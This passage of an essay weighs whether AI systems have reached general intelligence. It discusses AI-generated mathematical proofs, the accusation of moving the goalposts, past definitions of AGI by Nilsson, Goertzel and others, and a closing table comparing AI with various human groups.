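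A human expert would probably have put that result in the title. If the result holds up, its absence from the title suggests the model was better at proving the theorem than at recognizing its importance, though OpenAI may just have asked for a proof about matrices and got one. The case is clearer evidence that people now have proofs they haven't understood. The Fields medalist James Maynard says no human yet fully understands the proof of the Riemann hypothesis either.

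Whether the proofs contain new ideas is partly a separate question. Keating says OpenAI's October proof of the weaker hypothesis mostly combined ideas people had already toyed with but lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together. The proof of the full hypothesis looked completely different to him at first glance.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, thinks the medalists' objections will look weaker over time. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he points out that mathematicians already rely on theorems they don't fully understand. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for example, takes up thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. M. Levent Doğan, who wrote the other response, agrees with the medalists that understanding matters more than results. But he says universities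 have rewarded mathematicians for decades for the number of papers they publish, so it would be strange to blame machines for becoming very good at producing them.

Understanding is therefore worth testing, but it doesn't need its own measure. Explaining a proof and spotting an important step are tasks that a definition based on achieving goals already covers. The medalists have pointed out some goals that the benchmarks leave out.

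### Who moved the goalposts

People who think AI has already matched us often accuse skeptics of moving the goalposts by naming a test, waiting until AI passes it and then naming a harder one. This does happen, and Patel admits to having done it. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser (2026) writes that researchers used to redraw the boundary between people and machines after each advance, such as AI's victories at chess and Go.

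People sometimes had good reason to drop a test after a machine passed it. Chess seemed to be a good test of intelligence because people who play it well are usually good at other things too. Deep Blue played better than any of them but could do nothing else, so they were right to stop treating chess as a sign of broader ability. That reason doesn't apply to a system that passes the test and can also write a legal brief and debug a program.

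To judge whether people have changed the standard for general intelligence, we need to know what it was. In 2007, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin admitted that the term wasn't fully defined. Loosely, they wanted a system with some self-understanding and self-control that could solve many kinds of complex problem and learn to solve ones it hadn't known about when it was built. Today's models clearly solve many kinds of complex problem, but whether they meet the other criteria is debatable.

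Nils Nilsson set a much clearer standard in 2005. He said that AI would reach the human level when it could do most of the tasks people do for pay, and he wanted systems that could learn any of thousands of jobs, as people can. Someone who says in 2026 that AI hasn't met this standard isn't changing it. Joscha Bach, an AGI pioneer, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should learn better than we do after reading far less. Chollet proposed something similar in 2019, before most people had heard of language models.

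Other definitions were easier to meet. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that AGI was already here, because language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas separates how general a system is from how good it is. He says a calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. He thinks many people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence, or even a machine with a soul, which would mean they have raised the standard.

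According to Aguilera Briones, Google DeepMind put the language models of the time on the first rung of its 2023 scale, "emerging" AGI, and said that most earlier uses of the term matched a higher rung, "competent" AGI. So two people could read the same scale in 2023 and disagree about whether AGI had arrived.

Skeptics can protect themselves by committing to a test in advance. The AI critic Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage listed ten very different tasks and agreed that completing at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. Marcus pointed to the same list when he responded to Huang. This is fair, although some tasks, such as writing a Pulitzer-worthy book, leave plenty of room for argument about whether a system has succeeded.

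Goertzel's view of Astra is harder to test. He told Musser that it does only what he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. But speed counts if the measure is what someone can do in a given time, and the standard for a "creative spark" could keep shifting indefinitely unless somebody says what would count as one.

### The answers side by side

Each row of the table shows whether AI already exceeds a particular group of people. The same AI systems can exceed one group and fall short of another.

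| Measure | People compared | Does AI exceed them? | Main evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solving written problems in many subjects | A typical adult | Yes | Olympiad medals and doctoral-level questions | Exams state the problem clearly |
| Solving famous problems in mathematics | The best mathematicians | Yes, on many problems | The matrix multiplication exponent and the Riemann hypothesis | People chose the problems and guided some of the work |
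| Doing open-ended professional work | Epoch AI's staff | No | No model met the staff standard on any task | Epoch had dropped a task that AI could do |
| Completing paid projects | Freelancers | No | Claude Fable 5 matched them on 15.8% of projects | The result is from July, and newer models may do better |
| Learning a new game | Members of the public who finished it | Yes | GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions on 96% of levels | The games have fixed rules and clear goals |
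| Learning a job over several months | A new employee | Probably not | GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories | That score is from 2025 |
| Breadth of knowledge | Any one person | Yes | 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam | The exam also tests reasoning, and models still make confident errors |
| Power | A small-town mayor | No | Models have no legal authority or property | Businesses are giving AI systems more to control |
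| Understanding mathematics | A research mathematician | Unclear | New proofs, but a possible major result that OpenAI didn't announce | There is no agreed test |
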